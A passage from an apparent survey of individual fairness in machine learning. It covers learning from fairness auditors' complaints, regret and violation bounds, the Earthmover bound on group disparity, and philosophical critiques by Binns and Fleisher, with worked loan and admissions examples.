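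Evidence about predictions of reoffending supports the sceptics to some extent. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (Tan, Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked online workers to predict which defendants would reoffend. Dressel and Farid concluded that the COMPAS tool was no more accurate or fair than the workers. Tan and colleagues found that the workers and the tool made different decisions, but that combining the two did not significantly improve the predictions. If people's predictions are about as fair as the tool's, a distance learned from them is a doubtful standard for correcting the tool.

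This objection applies more to Wang and colleagues, whose respondents were predicting crime, than to Shah, whose respondents said how a system should treat people. But the annotators in Shah's similarity study saw the defendants' race in the heading, and this could have influenced their answers. A criminal record also depends on whom the police chose to stop and arrest. A more direct test of the influence of race would show the same pair of profiles to different respondents and change only the stated race of one defendant. If the answers changed, the judgments would contain a bias that few people would defend as a standard.

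Lahoti and colleagues suggest not asking judges to compare people from different groups. Judges rank the people within each group separately, and the method then links those at the same level, such as the top tenth of the women and the top tenth of the men. A judge who underrates all women equally would not affect the links, because the ranking among women would stay the same. But the links are fair only if people at the same level in each group are equally deserving, and rankings within groups can't establish that.

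## What can be learned when people can only point at unfair pairs?

Eliciting a distance in advance takes many judgments, often about people who will never apply. A lender could instead start making decisions and let someone object to the unfair ones. Gillen and colleagues proposed this in 2018, with a regulator in mind who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but cannot write down a formula for it.

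In each round, a batch of k people arrives, the learner gives each person a score, and an auditor inspects the scores. The auditor names a pair whose score gap exceeds the distance between the two people plus the tolerance, or reports that there is none, but never states the distance. The learner then receives each person's repayment outcome and updates its predictor before the next batch.

Two totals measure how well the learner does over T rounds. One is the number of rounds with a violation. The other is the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed predictor that would have been fair in every round. If both totals grow more slowly than T, their averages per round shrink towards zero. The guarantees for learning from an auditor hold for any sequence of applicants, even one an adversary picks.

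### An auditor who reports every pair

In Gillen and colleagues' main setting, the learner selects one person from each batch and receives a reward, such as the profit on a loan. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the person's d features, with unknown weights. The fairness limit applies to people's chances of being selected.

They make strong assumptions about the auditor. The distance must be a Mahalanobis distance, although the learner doesn't know its weights. The auditor must also report every pair above the limit, with no tolerance. In a batch of 20 people, the auditor must judge 190 pairs exactly.

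The learner keeps a guess of the distance for each pair in the batch. It treats these guesses as true and uses a linear program to find the selection chances with the highest expected reward. If the auditor objects to a pair, the guess for that pair was too large. If the auditor doesn't object and the gap between the pair's chances was as wide as the guess allowed, the guess was not too large. If the auditor doesn't object to a narrower gap, the learner can't tell whether the guess was too large, so it ignores the round for that pair.

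These guesses serve two conflicting purposes. To learn the distance quickly, the learner should guess near the middle of the remaining range, so that each objection rules out a large part of it. To maximize reward, it should guess high. Gillen and colleagues nevertheless achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, while capping the number of violations that exceed ε. This regret requires ε to shrink in proportion to 1/T, and the cap then grows with the logarithm of T. The cap also grows roughly with k²d², so doubling the number of features roughly quadruples it.

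The limit applies only to people in the same round. Gillen and colleagues restrict it this way because they want the learner to be free to improve on choices it made before it knew anything about the distance, and because no learner can guarantee both low regret and few violations if the limit also applies between rounds. The later work with auditors keeps this restriction. So if a lender refuses an applicant in January and approves an identical one in June, it hasn't violated the limit. The protection also depends on how the lender groups applicants into rounds, because an auditor never compares two kinds of applicant who never appear in the same round.

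### One complaint per round

Bechavod and colleagues drop most of these assumptions. Their auditor only has to name one violating pair per round, and can choose which. The distance only has to be symmetric and non-negative, and it can change between rounds, for example because a different auditor is on duty. Rewards don't have to be linear either. The learner scores people with a weighted mixture of yes-or-no rules from a class H, so a score of 0.45 means that rules with 45 per cent of the weight would approve the applicant. At the end of each round the learner sees everyone's true label.

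The learner minimises a combined loss. If the auditor reports the pair x and x′, where x has the higher score, the combined loss for the round is

expected number of errors + C × (h(x) − h(x′) − α).

If the auditor reports nothing, only the errors count. The weight C sets how many errors a given amount of unfairness is worth.

Suppose A and B from the loan example form one batch, with scores of 0.10 and 0.45, and only B would repay. The auditor considers them 0.1 apart and objects when their scores differ by more than that distance plus 0.2. The scores differ by 0.35, so the auditor reports the pair. With α = 0.1 and C = 30, the learner's expected number of errors is 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65 and its penalty is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, for a combined loss of 8.15. A predictor that satisfies the limit at α = 0.1 could score A at 0 and B at 0.2. Its expected number of errors would be higher, at 0.8, but its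 penalty would be 3, for a combined loss of 3.8.

The learner can compute this loss without knowing the distance. It can also minimise it with any ordinary online learning algorithm, by adding invented people to the batch. For each complaint, it adds C copies of the person with the higher score, labelled 0, and C copies of the person with the lower score, labelled 1. Here that means 30 copies of B labelled as defaulting and 30 copies of A labelled as repaying, the opposite of the truth. The expected number of errors on the copies is

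30 h(B) + 30 (1 − h(A)) = 30 (h(B) − h(A)) + 30.

This differs from the penalty only by a constant, which cancels out of the regret because it is the same for every predictor. In rounds without a complaint, the learner adds C copies of an arbitrary person with each label. These copies don't affect the regret, but they keep every batch the same size (62 in this example).

The copies push A's score up and B's down, and the formula doesn't stop this once the gap is acceptable. If the learner overshoots and scores A far above B, it can correct this only after a complaint in the other direction.

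### The price of the tolerance gap

In this example, the auditor reacts to excesses above 0.2, and the learner is compared with predictors that satisfy a tolerance α of 0.1. The tolerance gap ε is the difference, 0.1.

The proof depends on this gap between the tolerances. Whenever the auditor reports a pair at distance d, the learner's scores for the two people differ by more than d + α + ε, while those of any predictor in the comparison class differ by at most d + α. The learner's penalty is therefore higher by more than Cε, whatever d is. The learner can make at most k fewer errors in that round, because there are only k people. If C is at least (k + 1)/ε, each round with a violation therefore adds at least 1 to the learner's regret on the combined loss. A learner with low combined regret can't have many such rounds unless its regret in the other rounds is well below zero.

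The simplest algorithm that achieves low combined regret is called exponential weights. It starts with equal weights on all the rules in H and, after each round, shrinks the weight of each rule according to the rule's loss in that round, copies included. Bechavod and colleagues show that both the regret and the number of rounds with a violation are then at most

(C + k) √(T ln|H|),

where |H| is the number of rules. The limit on violations also needs an assumption that they added in 2022.

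With batches of two, 1,000 rules and ε = 0.1, C is 30 and the bound is 32 √(6.91 T). For roughly the first 7,000 rounds, this is more than T, so it guarantees nothing about violations. Bringing the average regret down to 0.05 errors per round takes about 2.8 million rounds. At 1,000 rounds a day, that is nearly eight years, and the auditor would have to inspect every batch. By then, the bound on violations would also be 5 per cent of rounds, or about 141,000.

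The auditor's sensitivity is usually fixed, but the lender can choose how to divide it between α and ε. The table shows the effect for an auditor who objects to excesses above 0.2. The last column gives (1 − α)/2, the lowest error rate that a predictor in the comparison class can have on two people at distance 0 with opposite labels.

| Tolerance gap ε | Comparison tolerance α | Weight C | Rounds until average regret is 0.05 | Lowest error rate in the comparison class |
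|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 15 | 0.8 million | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 2.8 million | 45% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 60 | 10.6 million | 42.5% |

A wider tolerance gap makes learning faster, but only because the learner is compared with stricter, less accurate predictors. Halving the gap nearly quadruples the number of rounds. Other changes have less effect. For example, increasing the number of rules from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of rounds.

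These bounds cover the worst possible order of applicants, labels and complaints, and real applicants may be much easier to learn from. Bechavod and colleagues suggest treating α and ε as constants, since human auditors notice only gaps above a certain size. If applicants are drawn independently from one population, the average of the predictors from all rounds is approximately fair for new people too.

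### An error in the proof

Bechavod and colleagues claimed in the 2020 version of the paper that the combined regret alone limits the number of violations, but they acknowledge in the corrected version of January 2022 that the proof was wrong. Each round with a violation adds at least 1 to the combined regret, but rounds without one can reduce it. The learner may make fewer errors than the predictor it competes with, because the learner can change its predictor in every round, while the competing predictor is fixed and has to be fair to every batch. Having fewer errors can offset what the violations add to the combined regret.

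The corrected bound subtracts a term R, the learner's errors minus those of the best fair predictor, counted only over rounds without a violation. If R is zero or positive, the original bound holds. If the learner instead averages 0.1 fewer errors per round than the fair predictor in those rounds, R is negative and its size grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. The bound then allows violations in about 9 per cent of rounds, however large T is.

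Bechavod and colleagues assume that R is not negative and give two informal reasons to expect it not to be very negative. First, if the auditor's idea of similarity fits the prediction task, some fair predictor will be very accurate and so hard to beat. Second, if batches are large and resemble one another, a predictor that is fair to one batch will usually be fair to the rest, so the learner gains little by switching predictors. The first reason doesn't apply when the auditor's standard conflicts with accuracy, which is when the constraint matters most. The second can still apply then, but it is weak for batches of two.

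The regret guarantee doesn't need the assumption. If the learner commits many fairness violations despite low combined regret, it must be more accurate than the best fair predictor.

A lender can also drop the assumption by choosing a much larger C. The learner can't beat its competitor by more than k errors per round, so if the penalty for each violation is far larger than k, that advantage can offset only a few violations. In the example with ε = 0.1, raising C from 30 to 410 guarantees violations in at most 5 per cent of rounds and an average regret of at most 0.05, but this takes about 470 million rounds instead of 2.8 million. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, apply the same idea by letting C grow with T, so their guarantees don't depend on the sign of R.

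### Panels of auditors

A single auditor may have biases that nobody else would accept as a standard. Bechavod and Roth argue that people who couldn't agree on one auditor might still agree on a representative panel. A pair then counts as a violation if at least a share γ of the panel objects to it.

Suppose five auditors privately put A and B at distances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each objects when the scores of A and B differ by more than their own distance plus 0.1. If the scores differ by 0.35, the first three auditors object.

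| Panel share γ | Objections needed | Distance that decides | Largest gap without a violation | Is 0.35 a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | yes |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | no |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | no |

For any one pair, the panel objects exactly when one particular member does. With γ = 0.6, that member for A and B is the third-strictest auditor on the pair, because the two stricter ones object whenever this auditor does. Bechavod and Roth use this to extend the analysis of a single auditor to panels. The deciding auditor can differ from pair to pair, since someone who is strict about income may be lenient about age.

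The panel's combined distance may break the triangle inequality even if every member's distance obeys it. For example, suppose a panel has three auditors and two must object. The first considers x and y identical and z completely different from both. The second considers y and z identical and x completely different from both. The third considers all three identical. The panel then puts x and y at distance 0, y and z at distance 0, but x and z at distance 1. The learner can handle this because it needs only a symmetric distance.

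Whatever the value of γ, auditors report the pairs that seem unfair to them. Bechavod and Roth point out that a lender can therefore vary γ to explore a range of compromises between fairness and accuracy using the same kind of feedback. But the lender can't simply reuse old complaints, because a different γ leads to different scores, and an auditor who objected to a gap of 0.35 might not object to one of 0.25.

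*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any rule for combining objections in which an extra objection never cancels a violation. For example, an objection from one trusted auditor might be enough, while without it four out of five auditors must object. If the trusted auditor sets the distance between A and B at 0.2, the deciding distance is 0.2. If the trusted auditor is the most lenient, at 0.5, the other four object first and the deciding distance is 0.3. Bechavod proves that every such rule is again equivalent to following a single auditor for each pair, except for trivial rules that always or never find a violation. The panel and the rule may both change in every round. A rule that finds a violation only when exactly one auditor objects would not qualify, because widening an unfair gap could prompt a second objection and cancel the violation.

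A single auditor has to name only one unfair pair, but members of a panel may have to name more. Suppose that a violation requires objections from two of three auditors. All three object to the pair A and B, and each also objects to one other pair, which is different for each auditor. If they report only those other pairs, no pair receives two objections, and the panel misses the violation that all three saw. Bechavod notes that auditors who can't trigger a violation alone must therefore report all their objections. With batches of 20 people, each auditor would have to check 190 pairs in every round.

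### When the lender never sees what refused applicants would have done

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it refuses everyone from one neighbourhood, it will never learn whether they would have repaid. Bechavod and colleagues assume that the learner sees all labels, so their method doesn't fit this case. Bechavod and Roth adapt it by changing the loss.

They give every refusal a loss of ½, whatever the applicant would have done. An approval has a loss of 0 if the applicant repays and 1 if not. The lender can always compute this loss because it sees whether approved applicants repay. Suppose it raises an applicant's score from 0.4 to 0.6. If the applicant would repay, the expected number of errors falls by 0.2 and the new loss falls by 0.1. If the applicant would default, both rise by those amounts. The new loss always changes by half as much as the expected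 number of errors, so a learner with low regret on one has low regret on the other.

The lender still has to approve some people to learn about them, which slows learning. Bechavod and Roth prove that the regret and the number of rounds with a violation both grow at most as T^(4/5). Their algorithm has to track every rule in H separately, which is feasible for a thousand rules but not for the enormous number of linear rules on a few dozen features.

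Their alternative repeatedly runs an ordinary training procedure, which returns the best single rule for a given set of labelled people, and adds random invented examples to make the results vary. It works only for classes with a small separator set, a short list of test cases on which any two rules in the class disagree at least once. Its bound is much worse, at T^(41/45).

The alternative also has to call the training procedure many times in each round. The auditors need to judge people's chances, and a single yes-or-no rule reveals little about them. Suppose one rule approves only the first of two identical applicants and another approves only the second. An even mixture of the rules is perfectly fair because it gives both applicants a 0.5 chance of approval, yet each rule alone has a score gap of 1. Bechavod and Roth therefore draw up to T rules per round and show the auditors the average.

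### A penalty that follows the complaints

The best value of C depends on how strict the auditors turn out to be. The learner may ignore the auditors if C is too low, and the regret grows if C is too high. Bechavod's 2024 method starts with a weight of zero, raises it in response to complaints and lets it decay slowly when there are none. It also needs fewer calls to the training procedure. With a tolerance of 0.1 and batches of two over a million rounds, the formula in the proof gives about 116,000 calls per round instead of a million.

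The table compares how the bounds grow. The last column shows the factor by which the number of rounds must increase to cut the bound on the average number of violations to a tenth.

| Method | Labels seen for | Regret | Rounds with a violation | Factor for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bechavod and colleagues, assuming R ≥ 0 | everyone | √T | √T | 100 |
| Bechavod, lowest regret | everyone | √T | T^(3/4) | 10,000 |
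| Bechavod, equal rates | everyone | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 1,000 |
| Bechavod and Roth, tracking every rule | accepted people | T^(4/5) | T^(4/5) | 100,000 |
| Bechavod and Roth, using a training procedure | accepted people | T^(41/45) | T^(41/45) | about 180 billion |
| Bechavod, lowest regret | accepted people | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) | 1 million |

Bechavod's bounds do not assume anything about R. The paper puts the rate of the 2020 method at T^(7/9) for both totals, so T^(2/3) is an improvement. However, Bechavod's main theorem sets the comparison tolerance to zero, so the learner is compared only with predictors that meet the strict condition. A lender can choose a less strict comparison, but this narrows the tolerance gap and weakens the guarantee on violations.

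### Learning when the distance is known

In *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) study the opposite case, in which the learner is given the distance from the start, so there is no auditor. It is also given the multiplier L, where the limit is L times the distance. It is not told how rewards depend on people's features or how common different kinds of people are. People arrive one at a time, drawn independently from a single population, and the learner chooses between two actions for each of them, such as approving or refusing a loan. It observes the reward only for the action it chose.

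Their learner never violates the constraint and needs no tolerance. The limit also covers everyone who might have arrived, not only the people in one batch. The learner begins by giving everyone a chance of 0.5, which is fair because it is the same for everyone. In the main version of the algorithm, it then revises its policy only when the number of rounds has doubled, so it makes at most 20 revisions in a million rounds. Between revisions, identical applicants have identical chances no matter when they arrive.

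Xue and colleagues separate the regret into two parts. Learning how rewards depend on features contributes about √T, as it would without a fairness constraint. The fairness constraint adds about T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when the number of features, d, is four or more. When d is three or less, it adds at most √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

Learning under the constraint takes more data because a fair policy is harder to describe. Without the constraint, the lender approves everyone on one side of a boundary and refuses everyone on the other, and d + 1 numbers are enough to define the boundary. A fair policy has to raise the chance of approval gradually across the boundary. The best way to do this depends on how many people are on each side, which can differ at every point along the boundary, so even a lender that knew all the rewards would have to learn it from data. The boundary has d − 1 dimensions,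 and the amount of data needed to learn a function over it grows very quickly with d.

With four features, the added loss over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), so cutting the average per round to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many rounds. With ten features, it grows as T^(8/9), and the same reduction takes a billion times as many rounds. Xue and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case when the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between people's features.

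This regret is measured against the best fair policy, so it doesn't include the reward the lender loses by being fair. Xue and colleagues show that this loss is proportional to 1/L² once L is large enough, so doubling L cuts it to about a quarter. This is because the best fair policy randomises only for people within 1/L of the boundary, and for them the two actions differ in reward by an amount of order 1/L.

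The bound for a learner with full knowledge of the distance deteriorates quickly with the number of features, while the bounds for learners that only receive complaints do not. This is mainly because the learners are measured against different benchmarks. Xue and colleagues compare their learner with the best of all fair policies, whereas Bechavod and colleagues compare theirs only with fair mixtures of the rules in H. If H consists of linear rules with ten weights, each of which can take 100 values, then ln|H| is about 46. In the example with batches of two and ε = 0.1, an average regret of 0.05 would then take about 19 million rounds, and doubling the number of weights would only double that. But the best fair mixture of those rules may be much less accurate than the best fair policy, and the bound doesn't measure the difference.

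## Is a decision fair once every pair meets the constraint?

A lender can meet the constraint for every pair of applicants and still approve one group much more often than another. Whether that is unfair depends on why the groups differ, but the largest possible gap in approval rates can be calculated exactly.

### How far apart two groups can be

Suppose A and C from the loan example belong to one group, and B and D to another. We can match A with B, who are 0.1 apart, and C with D, who are 0.4 apart. Under the strict condition, the score gap in each matched pair is at most the distance between its two members, so the groups' average scores can differ by at most (0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25. Matching A with D and C with B would give a weaker limit of 0.45.

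The Earthmover distance between two groups is the smallest average distance that any matching can achieve. If the groups differ in size, each person counts as a fraction of their group and may be partly matched to several people in the other group.

Dwork and colleagues prove that under the strict condition, two groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most the Earthmover distance between the groups. If the distance between people is a metric that never exceeds 1, some predictor that satisfies the condition reaches this maximum. The lender would reach it by copying the regulator's scale, which gives the groups averages of 0.35 and 0.60, a difference of 0.25. Its existing model gives them averages of 0.325 and 0.70, which differ by 0.375, so an auditor could tell from the averages alone that the model violates the strict condition for at least one pair. A tolerance of α raises the maximum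 by up to α, because each matched pair's gap can be that much larger.

The constraint guarantees parity only if the two groups have the same distribution of creditworthiness, not just the same average. Suppose one group has members at 0.2 and 0.8, and the other at 0.4 and 0.6. Both average 0.5, but the Earthmover distance between them is 0.2. A lender that scored people by their distance from 0.5 would give everyone in the first group 0.3 and everyone in the second 0.1 without violating the constraint.

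When the Earthmover distance between the groups is large, the constraint allows a large difference in treatment but doesn't require one, since a constant predictor treats the groups equally whatever the distance. *FairBED* (2026), which applies fairness to the design of experiments, similarly bounds group disparities by differences in the information that decisions may use. Allowing more information strengthens the individual guarantee but also permits any group disparity present in that information.

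### When the groups are far apart

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the problem with advertisements for loans. With 1,000 people, their example looks like this.

| | Lower credit scores | Higher credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Protected group | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 90 | 810 |

People in the same column are very close to each other and far from those in the other column. An advertiser shows a better offer to everyone with a higher score. This satisfies the constraint, but only 10 per cent of the protected group see the better offer, compared with 90 per cent of everyone else. If the columns are at distance 1, the Earthmover distance between the two groups is 0.8, so this is the largest difference the constraint allows.

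Now suppose the advertiser must also satisfy parity. Let p be the chance of seeing the better offer for people with lower scores, and q the chance for people with higher scores. Parity requires

0.9p + 0.1q = 0.1p + 0.9q,

which is true only if p = q. Everyone must have the same chance, so the advertiser can no longer use credit scores at all. Even if the regulator allowed the groups' rates to differ by 5 percentage points, p and q could differ by only 6.25.

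Dropping parity is also risky, because an advertiser who wanted to avoid the protected group could replace the lesser offer with a hostile message. The message would drive away 90 per cent of the protected group but only 10 per cent of everyone else, without violating any pair's limit.

As a compromise, Dwork and colleagues keep parity but relax the pairwise limits between groups, while still enforcing them within each group. They assign each member of the protected group a mixture of people from outside it. The assignment must spread the protected group evenly over the outsiders, give similar members similar mixtures, and keep the average distance between members and the people in their mixtures as small as possible. They then find the best fair predictor for the outsiders, taking into account the losses for the members assigned to them. Each member receives the average treatment of the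 people in their mixture.

In the example, a protected person with a higher score gets the same treatment as a higher-scoring outsider. A protected person with a lower score is treated like a lower-scoring outsider one-ninth of the time and like a higher-scoring one eight-ninths of the time. If the advertiser shows the better offer only to outsiders with higher scores, protected people with lower scores see it 89 per cent of the time, and both groups see it 90 per cent of the time overall. But an outsider with an equally low score never sees it. Dwork and colleagues prove that if we take each protected person's worst comparison with an outsider, the average excess can't be greater than the average distance in the assignment. Here both are 0.8.

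A simpler compromise would require parity and ignore distances between the groups. An advertiser or employer could then select the least suitable members of the protected group, perhaps to justify rejecting the group later. Keeping people who are assigned to each other as close as possible gives some protection against this. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to handle several protected groups that overlap.

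### A conflict of principles or a choice of distance?

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not rest on conflicting principles. The important question is why the groups differ, and each explanation has a corresponding individual measure and group measure.

| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
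|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted distance | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

Equal calibration means that a given score is equally reliable in both groups. For example, 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group. It allows approval rates to differ if repayment rates differ. To illustrate the adjusted distance, Binns imagines a college that concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The college would then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. A rejected applicant with 1550 from the more fortunate group could still complain about losing to someone with 1500 from the other group, but would be disputing the college's view of adversity.

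The Earthmover theorem supports this argument, provided the adjustment matches the groups' whole distributions and not just their averages. In the loan example, A and C are on average 0.25 less creditworthy than B and D. Suppose the regulator attributes this gap entirely to injustice and adds 0.25 to both A and C, raising them to 0.45 and 0.75. The average now equals that of B and D, who are at 0.3 and 0.9, but the Earthmover distance is still 0.15. A lender could satisfy every pair's limit and still approve one group 15 percentage points more often. To guarantee parity, the regulator would have to add 0.1 to A and 0.4 to C, so that each has an exact counterpart in the other group. Dwork and colleagues describe a philosophy of affirmative action along these lines, in which the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other.

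Binns accepts that an unadjusted distance conflicts with parity. The theorem shows that no method can remove that conflict once the distance is settled and the groups are far apart under it. If a regulator thinks injustice explains only half of the difference, requiring full parity would contradict the regulator's own distance. So the argument moves the dispute from choosing between two kinds of fairness to choosing a distance, and people may disagree about that just as strongly.

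Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness is superior because it treats people as individuals. A model uses only recorded features and gives the same score to everyone who shares them, even someone with an unusual history that the features don't capture. On this view, individual fairness generalises about very small groups, and only a case-by-case assessment would avoid generalising.

### Meeting both criteria in practice

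The February 2026 review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues covers 16 works that address both criteria. The most common approach is to train a model to minimise

prediction loss + λ₁ × group unfairness + λ₂ × individual unfairness.

Changing the weights λ₁ and λ₂ produces a range of compromises. Both kinds of fairness improve together in parts of this range, but there is little guidance on which weights to choose. The evidence is also narrow, because most of the experiments use Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. Most methods require data on everyone's group membership during training, and only 56 per cent of the works come with public code.

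Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite theoretical work for the claim that the two criteria are incompatible except in trivial cases. This agrees with the Earthmover theorem only if "trivial" covers every case in which the groups have matching distributions, however accurate or varied the predictor's scores are. Groups whose distributions almost match are also automatically close to parity.

Their own argument for incompatibility starts with a model whose scores differ between groups. The scores are then changed as little as possible to make them independent of group membership. The change must depend on the group, so two people with the same original score end up with different ones. The argument is correct for this method, but it treats the original scores as the standard of similarity. It also doesn't apply to larger changes, such as giving everyone a score of 0.5. Elsewhere they suggest that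 pairwise limits can reduce group disparities when the groups occupy well-separated regions of the data. The theorem suggests the opposite, because the limits allow larger differences between groups that are further apart.

Enforcing only individual fairness or only group parity can make the other worse. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a test on the Adult dataset in which a method for equalising outcomes between groups reduced individual fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could worsen group disparities. For example, a lender that approves C and D and refuses A and B satisfies parity exactly but violates the strict condition. If it switched to the regulator's scale, every pair would be within its limit, but the groups' approval rates would be 25 points apart.

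### Is similar treatment enough?

A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues from this case that individual fairness can't be the definition of fairness, because applicants who would have done well could rightly call their rejection unfair. In another case, the designers of a risk-assessment tool make it satisfy the constraint and then raise everyone's score. If they add 0.2 to each defendant's score, the gaps between scores don't change, but the tool now overstates everyone's risk.

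One reply is that these decisions are wrong for some reason other than unfairness. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) take this view in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, where they say that a university that interviews nobody may please no one but doesn't discriminate. Fleisher answers that fairness, on many accounts, requires a justification that the person affected could accept. A definition of fairness that permits clearly wrong decisions would also be less useful for making machine learning more ethical.

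A better reply is that the condition was meant as one requirement among others, as Dwork has said. The original framework combines it with the vendor's interest in good decisions; a lender, for example, earns nothing by refusing everyone. But the vendor's interest protects people only when it coincides with theirs, and the designers of a risk tool may lose nothing by overstating risk. A separate check of the scores against outcomes would reveal the overstatement.

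The condition may not always be necessary for fairness either. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that a rule of this kind would forbid sharp legal limits such as a minimum driving age, since people born a day apart are nearly identical.

### Who decides what counts as similar?

Fleisher's next two objections concern the distance. One is the familiar danger that a distance learned from human judgments will contain the judges' shared biases. The best reply is that people's judgments are evidence, which others can test against moral principles and group statistics. Fleisher recommends using group measures alongside any learned distance for this reason. The Earthmover distance is one such test. If a panel's judgments put two racial groups 0.4 apart, a regulator knows before anyone trains a model that the constraint would allow a 40-percentage-point difference in approval rates.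 The regulator can't tell from that number whether prejudice caused the distance, but can then examine the judgments behind it.

The other objection is that nobody can construct the distance without first deciding what is fair. Fleisher compares two universities. One learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions of success are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' SAT scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each university can satisfy the condition under a distance that takes race into account. The condition doesn't distinguish them, so people must already know which use of race is fair in order to choose the right distance.

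Dwork and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by asking for a distance that is public and open to revision. The first university would then have to publish and defend a distance that separates otherwise identical applicants by race. Fleisher finds some promise in a related reply, that a distance collects many moral judgments and the condition can then be used to find decisions that conflict with them. This gives individual fairness a practical role, but whoever makes the judgments still defines fairness. Publishing the distance also helps only if the people affected have some power to change it.

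### Values that may not fit on one scale

Fleisher's final objection is that some values have no common measure. Bridget and Claire apply to a university. Both have the same grades and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, while Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee can't choose between them. Claire then retakes the SAT and scores 1320. The committee still can't choose, although it would prefer her application with a score of 1320 to the one with 1300.

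Fleisher measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student and assumes that the committee's indecision means equal distances. Bridget's distance must then equal both Claire's distance before the retake and Claire's distance after it. But the retake brings Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can satisfy all three conditions.

The contradiction depends on treating indecision as exact equality. The committee could instead place Bridget 0.01 from each version of Claire, and the two versions 0.02 apart. These distances obey the triangle inequality and allow scores of 0.50 for Claire before the retake, 0.51 for Bridget and 0.52 for Claire after it. But a distance of 0.01 means Bridget and Claire should have nearly the same chance of admission, and the committee has said only that it can't rank them.

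A committee that didn't want to go that far could use the pairwise judgments of Jung and colleagues, which need no distance. It could require that Claire do at least as well with 1320 as with 1300, and set no limit on how differently it treats Claire and Bridget. Bridget would then have no protection if the university strongly favoured Claire. Fleisher sees a similar weakness in replacing the distance with a partial ranking. Fleisher concludes from all four objections that individual fairness is one tool among several, and that satisfying it is evidence of fairness that other evidence can outweigh.

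### Fair systems that are unfair together

The constraint usually applies to one system at a time, but people encounter many. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove that systems that are each fair can be unfair when combined.

Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for the job advertisement is 0. Their distance for household goods is 0.6, because one of them is much more likely to buy such goods. A household-goods advertiser bids for the likely buyer with probability 0.8 and for the other person with probability 0.2. An employer bids for each of them with probability 0.5. Both advertisers satisfy the strict condition. But there is only one advertising slot, and the household-goods advertiser outbids the employer whenever both bid.

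The employer's advertisement appears only when the other advertiser doesn't bid. The likely buyer sees it with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the other person with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The gap is 0.3, although the two are identical as far as the job is concerned. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that nothing done to an outcome after the random draw can break the condition, because that result covers only processing that depends on the outcome alone, and the other advertiser's bid also depends on the person.

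Dwork and Ilvento show that the problem can arise under any rule for choosing between bids. They cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which advertisements for science and technology careers, intended to be gender-neutral, reached men and women unevenly because certain groups' attention was in high demand.

Their remedy is to pick one of the advertisers at random first, and let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each is equally likely to be picked, each person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.25. But the slot stays empty more often, and in this example the expected number of advertisements shown to the two people falls from 1.5 to 1.

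Repeated decisions of the same kind can also widen a gap. Suppose one student has a 20 per cent chance of admission at each of five colleges, and another has a 10 per cent chance at each. If the metric places the students 0.1 apart, each college is fair. But if the colleges decide independently, the students' chances of getting into at least one are 67 and 41 per cent, a gap of 0.26. Dwork and Ilvento prove that the system stays fair in some cases. If it is fair so far and everyone has at least an even chance of at least one acceptance, it remains fair when another fair college joins that also gives everyone at least an even chance.

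Quotas can break the condition too. Suppose an employer must choose 20 people from a group of 10 and a group of 50 with the same range of ability, and at least 10 of those chosen must come from the smaller group. Everyone in the smaller group gets a place, but only one in five of the larger group does. Some equally able people therefore have chances of being chosen that differ by at least 0.8.

Group measures don't solve the problem of competing systems. If the household-goods advertiser mainly targets new mothers, an employer that wants to reach more women may bid more for women in general. It can reach equal shares of qualified men and women while still missing new mothers. The employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal this.

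### When people want different things

All loan applicants presumably want approval, but in other decisions people's preferences differ. Kim and colleagues describe a university that assigns interviews at a careers fair. Three equally qualified students each prefer a different employer. Since the students are at distance 0, the strict condition requires that all three have the same chance of each interview, so the university can't give each student their favourite. If it draws lots, each student gets their favourite only a third of the time.

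The condition can greatly reduce welfare in such cases. If there are n possible outcomes, and each is the favourite of an equal share of people and worth nothing to the rest, treating everyone identically achieves only 1/n of the possible total welfare. The decision-maker might also choose whatever the majority likes, at the expense of a minority whom the constraint was supposed to protect.

One alternative is envy-freeness, under which nobody may prefer another person's outcome to their own. This goes too far in the other direction, because a student with much lower grades could block a better student's interview by wanting it too. Kim and colleagues combine the two ideas. Under preference-informed individual fairness, for every two people i and j, there must be some treatment that

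- is within distance d(i, j) of j's treatment, and
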